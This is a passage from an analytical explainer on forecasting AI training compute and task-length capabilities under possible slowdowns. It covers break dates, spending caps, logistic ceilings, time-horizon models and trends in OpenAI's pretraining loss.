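| July 2027 | November 2038 | September 2033 | October 2029 | February 2029 |
| January 2028 | December 2034 | October 2031 | May 2029 | December 2028 |
| July 2028 | January 2031 | November 2029 | January 2029 | November 2028 |

The break date matters most when later growth is slow. If compute grows 1.4x per year after the break, a break one year earlier delays reaching the threshold by 3.8 years, because compute has to make up a year of fast growth at the slow rate. At 2.5x per year, the delay is only nine months.

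If budgets go flat, the date of the break is a bigger source of uncertainty than the pace of hardware progress. With a break in January 2028, Epoch AI's interval for that pace, 1.36x to 1.66x per year, puts the projected date between July 2030 and February 2032. Moving the break six months earlier or later gives a range from November 2029 to September 2033. Whether budgets go flat at all can matter even more. Growth of 1.4x per year after the break, rather than 2.5x, delays the projected date by more than five years if the break comes in January 2027, but by only ten months if it comes in July 2028.

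Breaks are hard to date even in hindsight. Epoch AI finds that the best scores on its Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024. It dates a similar but smaller acceleration in METR's task lengths to October 2024. In the 1e29 example, a six-month error in the break date shifts the projected date by almost two years if compute grows 1.4x a year after the break.

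A slowdown also makes a forecast more sensitive to errors in the starting level. If Grok 4 actually used twice as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, the October 2031 date becomes September 2029. If it used half as much, the date becomes November 2033. Under steady growth of 5x per year, the same error would shift the date by only five months.

If the break comes between January 2027 and July 2028 and growth afterward is 1.4x to 2.5x, compute passes 1e29 FLOP between January 2029 and July 2035. If growth never exceeds 5x, the earliest date is October 2028. If the eight combinations in the two middle columns are equally likely, the chance of passing 1e29 FLOP by the end of 2030 is five in eight. Adding a scenario in which growth stops before compute reaches 1e29 FLOP would lower that probability.

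### Separate paths for spending and hardware

A kinked exponential does not include a cause for the break. Forecasters can add one by projecting spending and compute per dollar separately and capping spending. Epoch AI did this in a 2023 model of when developers might train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

The model starts with a training run that costs $61 million in 2023. Spending then grows by 146 to 246 percent a year (about 2.5x to 3.5x), up to a cap of between 0.0137 and 1.46 percent of world economic output. Both ranges are 80 percent intervals. With output at $117 trillion, the cap is between $16 billion and $1.7 trillion, with a median of about $165 billion, and it rises as the world economy grows.

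Spending approaches the cap smoothly:

actual spending = cap × (1 − e^(−uncapped spending / cap))

Actual spending almost equals uncapped spending when uncapped spending is far below the cap. When uncapped spending reaches the cap, actual spending is 63 percent of the cap, and its continuous growth rate is 58 percent of the uncapped rate.

At the midpoint of the assumed growth rates, spending triples every year, so a hundredfold difference in the cap moves the slowdown by less than five years. Uncapped spending would reach the low cap in about 2028, the median cap in 2030 and the high cap in late 2032 or 2033.

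The model's spending projection has been fairly accurate so far. Its midpoint for 2025 is $534 million, close to the estimated $490 million for Grok 4. Epoch AI originally assumed that spending would grow 34 to 91 percent a year, based on the largest training runs, but in October 2023 it switched to an estimate based on all significant runs. The midpoint of the original range would have given only about $160 million for 2025.

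The technical appendix still uses the older rates. Its formula for gains from specialised chips also takes the larger of two numbers, but the 250x cap described in the text requires the smaller. Anyone reusing the equations would need to correct both the rates and the formula.

In this model, the end of hardware progress brings a one-off gain in compute per dollar because buyers keep their chips longer. Epoch AI assumes that they keep a chip for three years if chips improve 30 percent a year, but for 12 years if progress stops. Each chip then does four times as much work over its life.

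The same approach works for the 1e29 FLOP example. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, a run of that size would cost $98 billion, but the cost falls as chips improve. The table assumes that spending on the largest run grows 3.5x per year from $490 million until it reaches a fixed cap, while compute per dollar grows 1.49x per year.

| Cap on spending for one run | 1e29 FLOP reached |
|---|---|
| No cap | September 2028 |
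| $165 billion | October 2028 |
| $16 billion | January 2030 |
| $5 billion | December 2032 |

Without a spending cap, a 1e29 FLOP training run costs about $27 billion by the time developers can afford it, so a cap well above that amount has little effect.

These figures also help judge the break dates in the earlier table. If spending stops growing in January 2028, the largest run costs about $11 billion from then on, compared with only about $3 billion if it stops in January 2027. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, so a lack of money is unlikely to cause such an early break. Developers could still choose to spend the money on experiments or on serving users instead.

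Caps also produce lopsided forecasts. In a simulation where compute and algorithms approach their limits before meeting the requirement for transformative AI, it can take decades longer to arrive. Epoch AI's median arrival date was 2029, but its 90th percentile was 2084. The probability of arrival was 57 percent by 2030, 85 percent by 2050 and 91 percent by 2100.

### A logistic curve

A logistic curve has its slowdown built in. It needs no break date, but it does need a ceiling, and data from well below a ceiling contain almost no information about where it is. The equation shows why when one writes it for the reciprocal of compute:

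1 / C(t) = 1 / K + (1 / C₀ − 1 / K) · e^(−rt)

The ceiling, K, contributes only the small constant 1/K. At 5 percent of the ceiling, compute is about 5 percent below the exponential that it followed early on. That shortfall would be too small to detect given the errors of up to a factor of two that Sevilla and colleagues allowed for in each compute estimate.

The table shows four logistic curves that all pass through Grok 4's level, with initial growth of 5x per year.

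| Ceiling (FLOP) | Shortfall in July 2025 | 1e29 FLOP reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1e28 | 5% | never |
| 1.1e29 | 0.5% | April 2030 |
| 2e29 | 0.25% | March 2029 |
| 1e30 | 0.05% | November 2028 |

The data available as of July 2025 could not distinguish these curves, yet their projected dates range from November 2028 to never. The slowdown would stay hard to see for some time. With a ceiling of 1e28 FLOP, compute would reach half that level by spring 2027 and still be only about a factor of two below a continued exponential. Several models in a row that far below the exponential would reveal the slowdown, but a single estimate might not.

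The best-fitting curve can also depend on the choice of data. When Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in AI capabilities, a single straight line was the best fit for its fourth metric, but the other metrics showed a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models.

A forecaster who uses a logistic curve should take the ceiling from outside the trend, such as from an estimate of available power or money. Even then, the curve fits training compute poorly if only budgets level off, because compute would keep growing as chips improved, while a logistic curve always ends in a plateau. Projecting spending and hardware improvements separately represents that case better.

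### From compute to the length of tasks

Slower growth in compute would probably also slow progress in what AI can do. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates by how much, using METR's time horizon, which is the length of software tasks that AI agents complete with a given reliability, usually 50 percent. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

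Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the gain from better algorithms, so A · C is effective compute. E is the compute researchers use for experiments. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve, and λ measures how much additional experiments help.

Dividing the second equation by A shows that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E grows steadily, this rate settles at the value where E^λ and A^β grow equally fast. The growth rate of A is then λ/β times that of E.

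Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments each take a fixed share of research and development compute, which grows at rate g_R. If F is a power law with exponent γ, the growth rate of the time horizon is

g_Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · g_R

If the growth rate of AI's time horizon (the length of the tasks it can complete) is a fixed multiple of the growth rate of compute, halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the time horizon. Using one study's estimate of about 0.45 for γ and another's of 0.95 for λ/β, the multiple is about 0.89, so ten times as much compute lets AI complete tasks nearly eight times as long.

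The argument for a power law is that OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates between 2018 and 2025. If the other assumptions hold, γ must have been constant too, and only a power law has a constant γ.

Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within a family, the models use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute, so the logarithm of the time horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The slope should be the same for both families. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation in 30 data points, once each combination of model family and benchmark had its own starting level.

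The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained all three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text. The sizes therefore differed in their ratio of training data to parameters, which affects how much a model gains from its compute. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95 percent. But the data cover only two model families, and most of the time horizons are estimates from other benchmarks. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

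One forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, as The Information reported it in September 2025. Its other assumptions are that compute per dollar keeps improving at its past rate and that growth after 2030 matches growth from 2029 to 2030. In this forecast, compute stays near its old trend until about 2028 and grows more slowly afterwards.

AI would complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2029 if the old trend continued, and in 2033 with the slowdown. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. The time horizon at 80 percent is shorter, so more of its growth to one month happens after compute has slowed, as with an early break in the 1e29 example.

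They also tested two changes to the model. Adding human researchers as a second input made little difference, since halving compute growth would still cut time-horizon growth by about 45 percent. Assuming diminishing returns to compute mattered much more, lengthening the delay for week-long tasks at 50 percent reliability from two years to seven.

### When algorithms improve without more compute

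The model's most important assumption is that experimental compute alone limits algorithmic progress. This rules out a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems do the research and improve algorithms ever faster without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast applies only until such an acceleration begins.

There is now some evidence against a strict compute bottleneck. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, writes that extra research labour, much of it from AI, has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without hitting one. He thinks bottlenecks could still appear later and that a self-sustaining acceleration is "far from inevitable".

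The version of the model with human researchers gives an estimate of the labour needed to offset a slowdown in compute growth. If growth in research compute fell from 4x to 2x per year, the effective number of researchers would have to grow about 6.7x per year to keep the time horizon growing at the same pace. OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6x per year. Hiring could not produce growth that fast, but AI agents might for a while.

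Slower compute growth could also slow algorithmic progress in a way the model leaves out, because some improvements help only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 1e20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 1e25. If training runs stopped growing, developers would no longer gain efficiency by reaching the scales where such designs work well. Davidson expects this to slow a software-only acceleration just slightly, based on a guess about how AI companies measure algorithmic progress.

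Other forecasters model automated research directly. According to METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa built a simplified, eight-parameter version of the AI Futures Project's timelines model, which predicts that AI will do 99 percent of AI research and development by about 2032. In a July 2026 note, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham also examined whether the feedback from automated research could become self-sustaining.

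### The fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI's published record shows how abruptly progress can change. Cotra and Denain found a sevenfold acceleration in its pretraining loss, but the figure could be anywhere from fourfold to tenfold depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Raschka explains that the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a more recent model. These correspond to average probabilities (geometric means) of about 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct token.

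Steady growth in compute should make loss fall more and more slowly. Under the scaling law in Epoch AI's 2023 model, each tenfold increase in compute, split between a larger model and more data, removes about 30 percent of the loss that training can still remove. On such a curve, effective pretraining compute has to gain more than seven times as many orders of magnitude per year for loss to fall seven times faster.

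If OpenAI's earlier growth was a normal 1 order of magnitude per year, it would have had to rise above 7 orders of magnitude, or more than ten-million-fold per year, which is hard to believe. More plausibly, the earlier rate was very low. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits gw's explanation that OpenAI was catching up. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss, which kept falling before 2026, shows a less distinct acceleration.

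Some of the change may come from how it was measured. OpenAI tested the models on a small set of its own code, so a larger share of code in the training data could lower the loss without making the models better at everything. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the record may not correct for this. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would help separate the effect of more compute from that of better algorithms.

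A forecast of future loss depends heavily on which rate continues. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the recent rate, but more than three years at the earlier one. If the recent rate includes a one-off recovery, the time needed is probably somewhere in between.

A faster fall in loss does not necessarily mean that AI's abilities are improving seven times faster. Techkoll reports that METR sees no matching break in its own capability index or Epoch AI's. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning, which can raise test scores without lowering the loss. Techkoll also reports that Kaplan found large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic greatly improved capabilities but hardly changed the loss.

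Newer open models perform better than older ones with the same loss, and this improvement is about half as fast as that of the best open models overall. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives an interval of 35 to 75 percent for this ratio, but is unsure whether it applies to closed models. If it does, a forecast based only on loss would miss about half of the progress.

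The acceleration that Epoch AI dates to October 2024 is a more direct problem for Whitfill and colleagues, whose argument requires time horizons to grow at a constant rate through 2025. Time horizons instead began growing 40 percent faster. Reinforcement learning seems to have raised the amount of progress that came from each increase in compute. Growth in time horizons could still be proportional to growth in compute after such a change, but with a higher multiplier than the older data imply.

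A higher multiplier would shorten the projected delays. If time horizons grew twice as fast from the start of 2026 as in the original forecast, AI would complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability in the second half of 2027 instead of 2029. A compute slowdown starting in 2028 would then be too late to delay that milestone, but it could still delay progress to longer tasks and higher reliability.
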